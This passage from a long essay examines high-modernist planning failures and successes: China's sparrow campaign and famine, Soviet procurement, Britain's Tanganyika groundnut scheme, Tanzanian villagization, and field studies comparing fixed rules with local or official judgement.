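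The case for killing sparrows rested on a single figure, which Down To Earth's *World Sparrow Day 2025* (2025) gives as 4.5 kilograms of grain eaten per sparrow per year. People killed about two billion sparrows in 1958 and 1959 by smashing nests, shooting the birds with slingshots and banging pots until they fell from the sky exhausted. By that figure, the killing would have saved nine million tonnes of grain a year. The figure leaves out the insects that sparrows eat. Sparrows eat mostly grain and other crops in winter, but insects make up much of their diet in spring and summer, and as much as 70 to 80 per cent of it for fledglings. These insects include locusts, rice borers and planthoppers, all of which damage crops.

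In *Campaigning for Extinction*, Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated the damage this omission caused. They had no county records of sparrow numbers from before the campaign, so they used an ecological model to predict how well each county suited sparrows. If sparrows protected crops, the most suitable counties should have had the largest harvest losses when the sparrows disappeared. The researchers compared newly digitized harvest records from more and less suitable counties before and after 1958.

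Before the campaign to kill sparrows, a county's suitability for the birds was unrelated to its farm production. Afterwards, a county one standard deviation more suitable than another lost an extra 5.3 per cent of its rice yield and 8.7 per cent of its wheat yield. Frank and colleagues attribute 19.6 per cent of the national fall in crop yields during the famine to the killing of sparrows. *How killing sparrows contributed to the Great Chinese Famine* (Phillips and Wang, 2025), an interview with one of the researchers, puts the loss at 8 to 9 per cent of national grain yields.

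The government made matters worse by raising procurement quotas in the counties that suited sparrows, apparently because it expected them to benefit most from fewer birds. Mortality was 9.6 per cent higher in these counties, which implies nearly two million deaths, or between 4 and 12 per cent of the famine's total, depending on the estimate of that total.

This study comes closer than any other in this history to measuring an ecological connection that a plan ignored, but it has several weaknesses. It uses a county's suitability for sparrows as a proxy for their numbers, although suitability does correlate with later bird counts. It estimates differences between counties, so calculating a national total requires further assumptions about the less suitable ones. Those counties may also have suffered if insects spread from their neighbours, in which case the comparison would understate the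 damage. Other Great Leap Forward policies could have done more harm in the more suitable counties, though the results hold after controlling for steel production, livestock, farm machinery and quotas.

Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less vulnerable to locusts and planthoppers, did better in counties that had suited sparrows. This would be expected from the loss of insect-eating birds, but the evidence is more ambiguous than it appears. The state did not collect sweet potatoes, so farmers with higher grain quotas had another reason to grow them.

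### Whether force or ignorance killed people

Some readers of these studies will conclude that simplified plans had little to do with the deaths. On this view, bad agronomy reduced the harvests, but it took force to turn the smaller harvests into famine. Both countries had enough food to avoid mass starvation. The Soviet state took the food, and in January 1933 it closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus so that starving peasants could not leave. Its aid to Ukraine in 1932 was about 15 grams per person per day.

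An earlier famine supports this view. During the civil war of 1918–22, Bolshevik requisition squads seized grain from a countryside that officials knew little about, using quotas that had almost no connection with real harvests. Peasants responded by sowing about 35 per cent less land in 1921 than in 1916. About five million people died in the famine that began that year, although there were no collective farms of the kind Stalin later built. Seizing grain can therefore cause a famine even when the countryside is not very legible to the state. Collectivization weakened the peasants' ability to make the state stop. In 1921 their resistance helped to force Lenin to allow private trade again, but in 1932 Stalin had much firmer control of the villages.

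The argument from force works less well for China. The famine killed many people in the Communist Party's own rural base, including the home provinces of its top leaders, and showed little of the ethnic pattern found in the Soviet Union. Deliberate punishment is a poor explanation for this distribution of deaths, and a quota fixed before the harvest is a better one. Such a quota is itself a simplified description, since it represents a whole province's food supply by a single outdated number, so the coercion and the simplification were parts of the same procedure.

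None of these studies can separate the effects of Scott's four conditions. Every Chinese province had the same authoritarian government, the same ambitious leadership and hardly any organized opposition, and the Soviet provinces were much the same. Comparing provinces can show the effect of larger quotas or fewer sparrows, but not what would have happened under a government that voters could remove. The comparison with 1892 doesn't help much, because the regime, the property system and the planners' ambitions had all changed by 1932.

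Campbell, who farmed outside both countries, had much the same confidence in industrial farming as Verblud's planners, but he could not force anyone to work for him or hand over grain, and investors bore much of the loss. This fits Scott's theory, though one farm is weak evidence. The sparrow study gives more precise evidence of how two of the conditions worked together. Its estimate of two million deaths includes the effect of raised quotas, so it does not show how many people would have died from the same insect damage if quotas had been lower.

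### What reached Stalin and Mao

Soviet planners mostly lacked information about the fields around Verblud and the soils and swamps that Soviet agronomists never visited. Villagers had this information, but planners didn't ask for it and villagers had good reasons not to volunteer it. The failure of Campbell's farm, however, was known. Soviet visitors had seen the farm for themselves and admired it anyway.

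Stalin was well informed about the hunger. News of starvation reached Moscow after the poor harvest of 1931, but the government did not lower procurement. In August 1932 he wrote to his deputy Lazar Kaganovich that party committees in about fifty Ukrainian districts had objected to the quotas. He reduced the initial targets that year, but sent Kaganovich and Vyacheslav Molotov to enforce the reduced ones. When the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov wrote to him about hungry peasants along the Don, Stalin replied that they were sabotaging the state. The accurate Gosplan figures went to the highest officials, who kept them from the public.

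In China, much of the accurate information about harvests never got past village and county officials, who knew how little grain they had and reported more. The omission came from fear rather than from shortening the reports, so longer reports could have been just as false. Protecting people who reported bad news would have helped, as would inspectors who weighed the grain and did not answer to the officials they were checking.

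In July 1959 Mao's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to him criticizing the Great Leap Forward and its exaggerated reports. Mao publicly dismissed him and began a campaign against officials who shared Peng's doubts, which gave lower officials a reason to leave the truth out of their reports. The state then took too much grain from that autumn's harvest, and death rates peaked the following spring.

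Mao was also warned about his campaign against sparrows. Before it began, Zhu Xi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told him that Frederick the Great had tried to exterminate Prussia's sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of insects and had to import new birds. Zhu asked for more research before any decision, but Mao went ahead. VoxDev, a site on which economists summarize their research, blames the disaster both on a government that overrode scientific consensus and on a failure to anticipate second-order effects, although biologists had anticipated this one.

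In November 1959 the academy's party secretary, Zhang Jinfu, sent Mao a report with detailed figures on what sparrows eat. Mao read it and had it passed to the academy's scientists, and in March 1960 he replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests. The better report may not explain his decision, because by then insects had spread through the countryside and stripped the trees in many cities, and Mao could see the damage without reading about diets. Sparrows had almost disappeared from China. According to a Cato Institute brief on the study, rice and wheat yields returned to their original levels only by 1965.

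## Planned farming in Tanzania

Britain's plan to grow groundnuts (peanuts) in British-ruled Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania, is easier to examine than anything Stalin or Mao approved, because ministers based their decision on a written report, which they published in February 1947. The scheme collapsed within four years. In the 1970s the government of independent Tanzania carried out a much larger plan, moving millions of farmers from scattered homesteads into villages.

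### From 20,000 acres to three million

Britain was short of fats after the Second World War. It imported 95 per cent of its oils and fats other than butter, and India, once a large supplier, now needed its groundnuts at home. *Events Before O.F.C. Took Over the Groundnuts Scheme*, from a report by the state corporation that later ran the scheme, traces the scheme to a March 1946 proposal by Frank Samuel, managing director of the United Africa Company, a Unilever subsidiary. Samuel told ministers that modern machinery could quickly turn empty East African bush into groundnut fields, and he wanted to clear 2.5 million acres.

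According to Watkins, in *The Tanganyikan Groundnuts Scheme*, Tanganyika's director of agricultural production had proposed a far smaller project to Samuel, with 20,000 acres of groundnuts grown in rotation on 100,000 acres. Watkins relies on a 1950 book by Alan Wood, the scheme's former head of information.

The government sent three men to investigate Samuel's plan. Their leader, A. J. Wakefield, was a former director of agriculture in Tanganyika. The other two were a Colonial Office official and the head of the United Africa Company's plantations department, who was in effect judging his own employer's proposal. They spent just over nine weeks in Africa and covered 10,000 miles by air and 3,000 by road and rail. Rizzo (2006), in *What Was Left of the Groundnut Scheme?*, says they spent most of that time flying over the bush.

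The mission returned with a bigger plan than Samuel's. By 1952 the government would clear 3.21 million acres, three quarters of it in Tanganyika and the rest in Kenya and Northern Rhodesia, and divide the land into 107 farms of 30,000 acres each. The farms would produce just over 600,000 tons of shelled nuts a year. The mission estimated a capital cost of about £24 million, a clearing cost of a little under £4 an acre and a yield of 850 pounds an acre.

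It also forecast a harvest of 56,920 tons in 1948. The figure's apparent precision comes from multiplying the 150,000 acres due for clearing in the first year by 850 pounds per acre and converting to tons. The calculation includes no allowance for late machinery, a dry season or a failed field.

### Rain, soil and roots

Most of the early work took place at Kongwa in central Tanganyika. The mission had preferred the Southern Province, but the south had no adequate port or railway, while Kongwa needed only a short branch from an existing line. According to Esselborn (2013), in *Environment, Memory, and the Groundnut Scheme*, local people called the area the "country of perpetual drought", Tanganyika's governor advised against the site, and the best available records showed rainfall well below the minimum for groundnuts.

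Watkins says instead that practically no rainfall data existed. The two accounts can be reconciled, because the records critics relied on came from Dodoma, 50 miles to the west. The scheme's scientists replied that hills near Kongwa caught extra rain, and nobody had measured rainfall on the land itself for long enough to settle the matter. The existing evidence was discouraging, however. The MERL, a museum of rural life in Reading, reports that Kongwa had enough rain for the crop in only one year between 1947 and 1951.

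There was even less evidence on soil. In a note defending the scheme as agriculturally sound, Wakefield cited a sample of one fortieth of an acre, about 100 square metres, dug in a field where Africans were already growing groundnuts. The sample showed that groundnuts would grow there, but not whether machines could harvest them.

Groundnuts ripen underground, and the soil at Kongwa, a mixture of clay and sand, is easy to work when wet but sets like concrete once the rains stop. A family with a small plot can lift its crop before the ground hardens. The manager of a 30,000-acre farm had to lift everything in the same short period, with machines that kept breaking down. The clay, the dry season and the size of the fields together caused far more trouble than any of them would have alone. Watkins reports that when administrators later blamed the soil surveyors, the surveyors answered that their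 instructions had covered fertility but not compactness.

The mission treated the vegetation mainly as a sign of the soil beneath it. To speed up the clearing, it suggested hiring contractors "already equipped with the necessary machinery", but no such machinery existed. Bulldozers could flatten the thorn bush, but a mat of rubbery roots lay under it, and in the dry season the abrasive soil wore out a ploughshare in five hours.

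The crews improved their methods when their managers let them. Three bulldozers cleared 15 acres a day working separately, but 40 when two dragged a long chain and the third followed to push over any trees left standing. The crews ordered ship's anchor chain for this work, but an administrator in London cancelled the order because he couldn't see a use for it in the bush.

A trial farm would have revealed the roots and the hard ground within a year. The planners decided against one, and the Labour MP Ian Mikardo later defended the decision by saying that nobody could learn anything valuable about farming 100,000 acres from a cabbage patch. He was partly right, because a small trial can mislead when the harm grows with the size of the scheme, as with wells that share groundwater. Rosette virus, a groundnut disease, was also more likely to spread once the crop covered whole districts. But the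 most expensive problems at Kongwa would have appeared on the first few hundred acres.

### What ministers heard before they agreed

John Strachey, the Minister of Food, first saw the report on a train to north Wales on 27 September 1946. According to *‘The Poison of the Official Pen…’* (2022), a chapter from Nicholas Westcott's history of the scheme, Strachey's private secretary began leafing through the bulky, black-bound document, became engrossed and handed it to him at Crewe. Strachey was convinced by the time they returned to London.

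Other departments were less enthusiastic, and Wakefield and his Colonial Office colleague spent the next three months defending the plan against their criticisms. Eric Roll, a senior official at the Ministry of Food, thought his ministry should help overcome "any inertia or scepticism" elsewhere in Whitehall. According to Esselborn, the scheme's supporters considered the Colonial Office, which knew the territory best, too slow and conservative, and deliberately bypassed it by giving control to the Ministry of Food.

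In 1946 a Colonial Office mission on groundnuts in West Africa made specific written objections to Wakefield's paper. Its agronomists thought it almost impossible to find very large blocks of East African land uniform enough for machines, and they doubted that the groundnut suited large-scale mechanized farming at all. The scheme's own investigators went to the United States, the model for the idea, and found that growers there often preferred mules to tractors and mostly had rather small fields. Westcott, in *Imperialism and development*, refers to "the gravest doubts of agriculturalists and economists".

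On 25 November the government told the House of Commons that it would go ahead with the 1947 programme but wait before deciding on the full scheme. The Cabinet gave its approval in January. Hansard (1947), the record of parliamentary debates, shows that the White Paper of 5 February contained the mission's report itself, along with the government's decisions and its reasons for them.

According to *Government Adoption of the Scheme*, from the same corporation report, the White Paper also emphasised the risks, promised "continuous review" and acknowledged that experience might force a radical change of plan. It was already clear that tractors might not arrive in time. The Ministry of Food had also recalculated the mission's figures on less favourable assumptions, which raised the estimated cost of a ton of nuts from about £14 to about £18, and the White Paper's calculations used a yield of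 750 pounds an acre instead of 850.

MPs, members of the Labour Party and the colonial authorities in Tanganyika objected that the scheme would take land from Africans. *Primitive Accumulation in the East Africa Groundnut Scheme* (Sutton, 2024) reports that the government responded in the White Paper by stating that the land would eventually return to the colonial government. The agronomists' objections had less effect, and the government declared the plan "agriculturally sound" even though the Colonial Office mission had disputed this.

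### What £36 million bought

Esselborn gives most of the figures needed to compare the plan with its results:

| | Planned | Achieved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land cleared in 1947 | 150,000 acres | About 5 per cent of that |
| Land cleared by the end of the second year | 600,000 acres | Under 50,000 acres, perhaps only 13,000 of them fully cleared bush |
| Yield per acre, 1948 | 750 pounds | 540 pounds |
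| Land cleared in all | 3.21 million acres | Less than 7 per cent of that |
| Capital | £24 million | Nearly £36 million written off |

The government abandoned the scheme in January 1951. By 1955 nearly nine tenths of the cleared land lay uncultivated because it had proved unsuitable for crops. The scheme had imported more groundnuts as seed than it ever harvested. At Urambo, the western site, rosette virus became so common that the authorities banned the crop for several years.

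Low yields alone would not have made the scheme fail. At £18 a ton and 750 pounds an acre, each planted acre cost about £6 a year. If that cost stayed the same and the yield fell to 540 pounds, a ton would cost £25, still well below the 1947 market price of about £40. The cost of clearing the land was a much larger problem. The plan allowed about £7.50 of capital per acre, including buildings and equipment, but the sum written off comes to at least £160 per acre cleared. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the money also paid for a railway and port works meant for a much larger area, but the gap is more than twentyfold. The corporation concluded that machines could clear the bush but not "at an economic cost".

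Scott discusses the scheme as a forerunner of Tanzania's later resettlement, and his four conditions help explain why it did much less harm. The taxpayers who lost their money could vote in Britain, although the Africans on the land could not. Newspapers criticized the scheme from its first year, the Conservatives campaigned on it in the 1950 election, and the law that created the corporation capped its borrowing at £55 million. Esselborn writes that the final decision to stop was triggered when borrowing approached that limit.

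Smaller farms later did well on some of the same land. In the Royal African Society's *Developing African agriculture* (2020), Westcott says Kongwa went back to cattle, which the Gogo people had kept there before the scheme. Local farmers grew tobacco on cleared land in the west and cashew nuts in the south. He thinks these uses would have been better for the country from the start, at a fraction of the cost.

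### Villages along the road

Julius Nyerere, who led Tanganyika to independence in 1961, also wanted to change how its people farmed, but for their benefit. Most rural families lived in scattered homesteads, where the state could hardly afford to bring them schools, clinics or clean water. He argued that they first had to live in proper villages. He called the new settlements *ujamaa* villages, from the Swahili for "familyhood", and hoped that villagers would come to farm some of their land together.

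In 1968 Nyerere wrote that nobody could be forced into an ujamaa village. By 1973 only about two million people, some 15 per cent of the population, lived in one. That November he made living in villages compulsory. Officials, soldiers and militia moved families by truck, and in some districts they burned or pulled down houses so that people could not go back. By 1976 officials counted about 13 million villagers. Many had not moved, because officials registered densely settled areas as villages. Scott estimates that five million or more did move. He considers the campaign much milder than Soviet collectivization, with little killing and no mass famine.

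The planners often put the new villages beside main roads, with the houses in rows, where a truck could reach them easily and an official could count the houses from the road. Farmers had chosen their old sites for other reasons. A household might plant both a damp valley bottom that still gave a crop in a dry year and a slope that drained well in a wet one, much as the villagers of Novoselok spread their strips over different soils. It might also graze animals on land it was resting and live close enough to its grain to chase off birds and wild pigs.

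The harm from concentrating everyone in one place depends on how these needs combine. Suppose 250 families each plant 2 hectares and leave 6 hectares resting so that the soil recovers. They need 2,000 hectares in total, and if all the land around the village were usable, the farthest field would be 2.5 kilometres away. If each family also keeps five cattle and each animal needs 4 hectares of grazing, the village needs 7,000 hectares and the distance grows to 4.7 kilometres, roughly an hour's walk each way. People who can't spare two hours a day will plant the near fields every year, which exhausts the soil, and graze their animals close to home, which strips the ground. A list of the village's resources would show no loss, because the families, fields and cattle are the same as before the move.

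Scott reports that roughly 60 per cent of the new villages stood on semi-arid land unsuited to permanent cultivation, so farmers had to walk long distances to workable plots. Arranging the houses in rows probably did less damage than the choice of site, although it left little room beside a house for a banana grove or a cattle pen.

### Drought, prices and the harvest

Tanzania had to import large amounts of food between 1973 and 1975. Nyerere said the 1.2 billion shillings spent on it would have bought a cow for every family in the country. Scott's explanation, that the disruption led to the imports, is incomplete. The rains were poor in 1973–74 and 1974–75. The government also paid farmers low prices for maize, which gave them a reason to grow less of it or sell it illegally. By official counts, most of the growth in the village population came after mid-1974, too late to have reduced that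 year's harvest.

State purchases of maize recovered later in the decade, after the rains returned and the government raised the prices it paid. This suggests that the villages had not permanently ruined food production, but it isn't conclusive. The purchases measure what farmers sold to the state, not what they grew, and higher official prices could have drawn grain away from illegal traders without any increase in the harvest.

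Cashew farmers who moved had to leave their trees behind. Southern farmers had made Tanzania one of the world's largest cashew producers, but output fell by more than half within a few years of the moves. Distance made the trees harder to tend, because bush soon overgrows them if nobody weeds around them, and collecting the nuts takes many trips. Official cashew prices were also low, and a fungal disease spread through the groves from the end of the 1970s. The moves very likely contributed to the fall, but their share of it can't be reliably estimated.

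### Schools and a national identity

Nyerere had also promised schools and water, and the villages had more success with these than with farming. In *Long-Run Effects of Villagization in Tanzania*, the economist Philip Osafo-Kwaako compared areas that the campaign had affected to different degrees. Decades later, the more heavily affected areas had more schooling and public goods. One would expect this if a school can serve more children when they live nearby. The finding doesn't show that the moves had to be compulsory, or that the families who lost their fields were better off overall.

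Carlitz, Morjaria, Mueller and Osafo-Kwaako (2022), in *State-Building in a Diverse Society*, looked at what the schools taught. Tanzania has more than a hundred ethnic groups, and children in the new villages received political education that stressed the nation. The researchers compared people across both places and age groups. If a district differed for a reason that predated the policy, such as better land, its older residents should differ too, whereas any effect of the schools should be greatest among people young enough to have attended them.

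They found lasting positive effects on national identity and on how legitimate people considered the state, and they think the lessons' content is the most likely reason. This result matters more because Tanzania has been more peaceful than several of its neighbours, though the study can't show that the villages prevented a war.

The same people, however, demanded less democratic accountability, which makes the benefit harder to judge. A citizen may regard a government as legitimate because it has served him well or because his school taught him not to question it. In Scott's terms, the policy may have built a nation while weakening the civil society that could have resisted the next bad plan. The villages failed to modernize farming but partly succeeded in building a state, and there is no common unit for weighing one result against the other.

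### What the approval records show

Officials mostly didn't know what the villagers knew about their land. The villagers knew which fields held water in a dry year, but officials were under pressure to move people quickly and didn't ask them, so that kind of knowledge couldn't reach Nyerere in a report. He did know the argument against force, which he had made himself five years earlier, but he overruled it.

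The groundnut scheme comes closer to testing the effect of what a plan leaves out. Some of what ruined it was unknown in 1946, above all the cost of removing roots at Kongwa. The 1946 report could have said that nobody had yet done this work on such a scale, but it described the task as a matter of hiring contractors.

The doubts about rainfall, uniform fields and mechanized groundnuts were available before the Cabinet decided. Whether they were overruled depends on who counts as the approver. Critics inside Whitehall argued with Wakefield for three months, and the Colonial Office's agronomists had commented on his paper. Some of their points may never have reached the Cabinet, and comparing the departmental papers with the final Cabinet submission would show whether they did. But Strachey and his officials knew that serious critics existed and treated them as an obstacle, so the Ministry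 of Food is best described as having overruled the objections.

Strachey's response to later bad news supports this reading. At the end of 1947, with about 5 per cent of the year's clearing done and spending at double the budget, the official review found no more reason to doubt the scheme than a year earlier. In March 1949 Strachey still insisted on the "absolute rightness" of the original decision. This evidence is weakened by the fact that his reputation by then depended on the scheme, so he had more to lose by changing his mind than in 1946. Even so, one more paragraph on Kongwa's rainfall seems very unlikely to have stopped him.

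The argument that omissions mattered is stronger for members of Parliament. They had the mission's full report and a general warning about risk, but the government told them the plan was agriculturally sound without disclosing that its own agronomists disagreed. The Conservatives had every motive to attack a Labour scheme, yet they supported it at first. Had they known of the governor's advice and the Colonial Office's comments, they might at least have asked for a trial farm. The White Paper included the whole report, so one more sentence saying who had objected and why would have fit.

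## Comparisons across many projects and field trials

German forestry, Brasília, collective farming and Tanzania's planned villages became famous because they went wrong. They can show how a plan fails, but not how often similar plans fail. Suppose a government carries out 1,000 schemes and consults local people on 100 of them, and one scheme in ten fails with or without consultation. Of the 100 failures, 90 would be schemes on which officials had not consulted local people. A historian who studied only the failures would find this mistake in almost all of them, even though consultation would not have lowered the failure rate.

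The historian could discover this only by looking at the 900 successes too. Since Scott wrote, some researchers have compared projects without selecting them for failure. Others have run experiments that randomly determined whether officials would follow a fixed rule or somebody's judgement.

### Plans that worked

Paul Seabright opened his 1999 review of *Seeing Like a State* in the London Review of Books with a success story. In the early 1970s Aimé and Véronique Guibert, a wealthy couple who had never made wine, bought land in the Languedoc in southern France. Two professors, the wine scientist Émile Peynaud and the geologist Henri Enjalbert, told them that the site had a theoretically ideal microclimate and that, with the right vines and up-to-date methods, it could match the great wines of Bordeaux. The Guiberts believed them, and a French guide compared their first declared vintage,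 the 1978, to Château Lafite.

Seabright says that when he starts telling this story, nobody expects it to end well. He calls this a narrative bias. In his view, people like stories in which textbook knowledge fails, but they forget this preference as soon as a child falls ill or they have to board an aeroplane. He thinks this bias influences how Scott tells his stories, without Scott noticing it.

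Seabright finds one of Scott's arguments compelling, which is that some planners mistook visual neatness for good order. In one Ethiopian resettlement village, a farmer had to move his large, well-built house about twenty feet to bring it into line with its neighbours. But Seabright also finds a more ambitious argument in the book, that all systematic plans based on simplification are bound to fail. If this means only that plans disappoint their keenest supporters, he considers it a truism. If it means that nobody should have attempted them, he considers it wrong. He admits that Scott never quite says it, and objects that Scott implies it by listing Soviet collectivization and modern scientific agriculture together as tragedies. To Seabright, this is like saying that "Stalin and Delia Smith have both had problems with egg dishes". (Smith is a British cookery writer.)

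His main counter-examples are farming and public health. He accepts that scientific agriculture has caused serious environmental problems, but points out that the share of people in grinding poverty when he wrote was almost certainly the lowest in history. He argues that infant mortality fell almost entirely because modern hygiene replaced folk practices, such as cutting umbilical cords with dirty, rusting sickles. Italy's infant mortality rate just before the Second World War was the same as Uganda's when he wrote.

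Scott's book already limits its attack to planning that shuts out local knowledge, so a successful vaccination campaign doesn't contradict him. The vineyard may not either, because Peynaud had spent decades advising Bordeaux châteaux and presumably drew on that practical experience as well as on a textbook. The vineyard is also a single case that Seabright chose because it succeeded, so it has the same weakness as Scott's cases.

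Scott's answer makes his claim hard to test, however. Nearly every successful plan must have used some local knowledge, and nearly every failed one must have ignored some. If people decide afterwards whether the knowledge used or the knowledge ignored mattered more, no case can count against his claim. To test it fairly, researchers have to establish how much local judgement a project allowed without looking at its outcome.

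The Green Revolution shows how large the successes can be. From the 1960s, breeders at international research centres developed high-yielding varieties of wheat, rice and later other crops, which farmers across Asia and Latin America grew with more fertilizer and irrigation. Breeders released improved varieties of different crops in different years, so when a country could benefit depended partly on what its farmers already grew. *Two Blades of Grass* (2021), by the economists Douglas Gollin, Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Wingender, uses these differences in timing to estimate that the new varieties raised yields by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010. It also estimates that a ten-year delay would have cost the developing world 17 per cent of its income per person in 2010.

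The yield estimate is more reliable than the income estimate, which depends on a model of how better harvests affect the rest of an economy. Neither estimate fully subtracts the harm from depleted groundwater or pesticide poisoning. But these losses would have to be enormous to cancel a gain this large, and anyone who counts scientific agriculture among the failures should say how large they think the losses are.

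The Green Revolution doesn't fit the pattern of Scott's disasters very well. Its seeds came from a simplified, centralized science, but many other people could reject or alter them. A farmer could usually try the new seed on one field and go back to the old seed if it did badly, whereas Chinese peasants had no such choice about close planting. Breeders in national programmes also crossed the international varieties with local ones to suit local pests and soils.

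### Straight streets in Tanzanian cities

Tanzania planned city neighbourhoods while it was moving farmers into villages. Under the Sites and Services programme, officials marked out plots and provided basic infrastructure on empty land, and families then built their own houses. In *Planning ahead for better neighborhoods*, Michaels, Nigmatulina and colleagues (2021) studied what had become of these areas in seven cities some thirty years later.

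Michaels and colleagues compared land just inside a project's boundary with land just outside it. Land near the boundary should have similar soil, slope and distance from the city centre on both sides, so a sudden change in housing there is probably due to the project. In a 2017 version of the study, they explain that the land outside had also been empty at the start and that they measured the results with satellite images and surveys. By the 2010s, the planned areas had larger buildings, more regular layouts and better housing.

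The regular pattern of buildings shows only that the officials' plot layout lasted. The larger and better houses are the important finding, because families chose and paid for them. A likely reason is that nobody building a single house will set aside land for a road to serve the next fifty, and adding the road after those houses are built requires demolition. Somebody has to reserve the land first, and a simple grid is a cheap way to do it.

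The comparison has limits too. Officials may have drawn the boundaries to include the better land, and more prosperous families may have moved to the planned side. The planned areas attracted somewhat better-educated residents, though Michaels and colleagues judged that difference too small to explain the gap in housing. Better houses in the planned areas also don't show that the city's poorest people gained, since they may not have been able to afford the plots. The study doesn't measure the street life that Jane Jacobs cared about. About half of the projects upgraded existing squatter settlements instead of starting on empty land, and the researchers had no good comparison for those.

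These neighbourhoods were highly legible and did well, which counts against treating straight lines as a warning sign. Their plans, like the grids of Manhattan and Barcelona, set out the plots and left the houses to the residents. In the rural villages, which were equally orderly, officials also decided how far people would live from their fields.

### Judgement inside the bureaucracy

Large organizations face a version of this problem when headquarters decides how much freedom to give field staff. Dan Honig, a scholar of public management, studied this in foreign aid for *Navigation by Judgment* (2018). He assembled a database of overall success ratings for more than 14,000 projects by nine aid agencies. He then measured how much freedom each agency gave its field staff and compared its ratings in stable countries with those in fragile, unpredictable ones.

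Projects generally did worse in fragile countries, but the ratings of tightly controlled agencies fell further than those of field-led agencies. The advantage of field-led agencies was greatest where results were hard to measure. An official in a distant capital can check how many kilometres of road a contractor has built and reasonably set a target for it. It is much harder to set a target for how well a finance ministry works, and staff who must meet one may neglect the work to produce the number. Honig also compared eight projects by the American and British aid agencies in Liberia and South Africa, which let him trace how control from above affected daily decisions.

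Nine agencies is a small sample, and they differ in more than the freedom they give their staff. An agency that trusts its staff may also hire better ones. Most ratings came from the agencies' own evaluations, and some agencies may rate more generously than others. Honig partly addressed this by comparing each agency's ratings across countries, which removes any generosity that is the same everywhere. The people who gained freedom in his study were also agency employees, often foreigners, and a project led from the field can still ignore local villagers.

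An experiment can rule out the possibility that better organizations choose looser rules. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports one on pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat. Inspectors there normally decided which industrial plants to visit. This freedom can be useful, but it also lets them avoid a plant whose owner has bribed them or has powerful friends. Working with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, Duflo and colleagues doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random.

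Doubling inspections raised compliance only slightly. To explain this, Duflo and colleagues built a statistical model of how the board chose its targets and how plants responded. When the board chose for itself, it concentrated on the plants it expected to be dirtiest. Half of all plants received less than one visit a year, while the worst suspects might receive ten. According to the model, the visits the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. In a 2014 draft, Duflo and colleagues also estimated that an average visit in the group with extra inspections cost plants only about half as much as an ordinary visit, because it was less likely to be to an extreme polluter.

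A factor of three could arise in a hypothetical district of 100 plants where ten are extreme polluters and only those ten would clean up after a visit. Twenty random visits to different plants would reach two of the ten on average. If inspectors instead used rumours, smells and old files to choose twenty plants, and six of those were extreme polluters, their visits would get three times as many plants to clean up but still miss four of the extreme polluters.

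Duflo and colleagues found a similar mixture of skill and ignorance in Gujarat. They concluded that the board had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. The factor of three comes from a simulation, so it depends on the model as well as the experiment. An average gain from discretion shows that replacing inspectors' choices with random ones would have done more harm than good overall, but inspectors may still have been dishonest at some plants.

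### A formula and the neighbours

Governments often have much better rules than random visits, and the Indonesian government used one to decide which households should receive cash. Most poor Indonesians have no pay records, so officials can't check their incomes. The country's main cash programme aimed to reach the poorest third of households, but the World Bank estimated that 45 per cent of its money in 2005–06 went to people who were not poor and that 47 per cent of the poor got nothing. Protests followed, and more than 2,000 village officials later refused to take part in the programme.

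Neighbours might do better, since they can see that a family in a large house has fallen on hard times. (Seabright himself had made the theoretical case for such local information in a 1996 paper.) They might also favour their relatives. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, tested both possibilities with the Indonesian government in 640 neighbourhoods, each with an average of 54 households. Chance decided which of three methods each neighbourhood would use:

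- Under the formula, government staff visited every household and recorded 49 facts, such as the type of roof, the head's education and whether the family owned a motorbike. A computer used these to predict how much the household consumed. In the survey data behind the formula, such facts explained only about half of the variation in consumption.
- Under the villagers' ranking, people met and compared all the households. A facilitator hung a string across the room, with "poorest" at one end and "most well-off" at the other, and residents told him where to put a card for each household.
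- Under the hybrid, villagers made the ranking first, and government staff then applied the formula to the households near the bottom.

Selected households received a single payment of 30,000 rupiah (about $3), slightly more than a day's wage for a labourer. An independent company had surveyed consumption beforehand. Alatas and colleagues counted an error whenever a household below the poverty line of roughly $2 per person per day got nothing or a household above it got paid.

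| | Formula | Villagers' ranking | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Households wrongly included or excluded | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Correlation with surveyed consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Correlation with neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Correlation with people's views of their own poverty | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Complaints left in a box, per neighbourhood | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
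| Cost per neighbourhood, including villagers' time | $153 | $110 | $213 |

The formula made slightly fewer mistakes than the villagers on the government's own measure. Most of the villagers' extra mistakes involved households close to the poverty line, and among the very poorest households the villagers did at least as well as the formula. When the researchers simulated a programme of normal size, they found no statistically significant difference between the methods in how much poverty remained.

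Favouritism was not the reason the villagers did worse. In half of the neighbourhoods with meetings, only a handful of people chosen by the local head attended, and the error rate was the same as when everyone could come. Leaders and their relatives were less likely to receive money under the villagers' ranking than under the formula. Tiredness may have contributed. Ranking everyone took about 1 hour 40 minutes, and the first household ranked was about 6 percentage points less likely to be misjudged than the last, though chance could explain that difference.

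The main reason appears to be that villagers meant something else by poverty. They ranked widows as poorer than other people who consumed the same amount, and households related to local leaders as richer, perhaps because such families could expect help in a bad year. Villagers also had information the formula lacked. Among households the formula scored alike, they tended to rank those that consumed more as better off.

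Which method is more accurate therefore depends on how errors are measured, as in Shannon's theory of shortening messages. The formula is slightly better at matching a consumption survey, while the villagers are clearly better at matching how people see themselves and one another. The government had a reasonable claim to set the goal for its own money, but the villagers' definition, which takes account of what might happen to a family next year, is also reasonable.

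Combining local and expert knowledge doesn't always improve on both. The hybrid cost the most, made as many errors as the villagers and pleased people less. Its formula was meant to stop local leaders from cheating, which they weren't doing. Alatas and colleagues suggest using the formula first, so that villagers could then add very poor families it had missed.

The small payment limits how far these results apply. Few leaders would risk their reputation for $3, but a monthly payment might tempt more of them. Villagers were also taking part for the first time, so they had no chance to learn how to manipulate the meeting. Formulas have the same problem, since people can learn to hide assets that the formula counts, such as a motorbike.

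### What seaweed farmers overlooked

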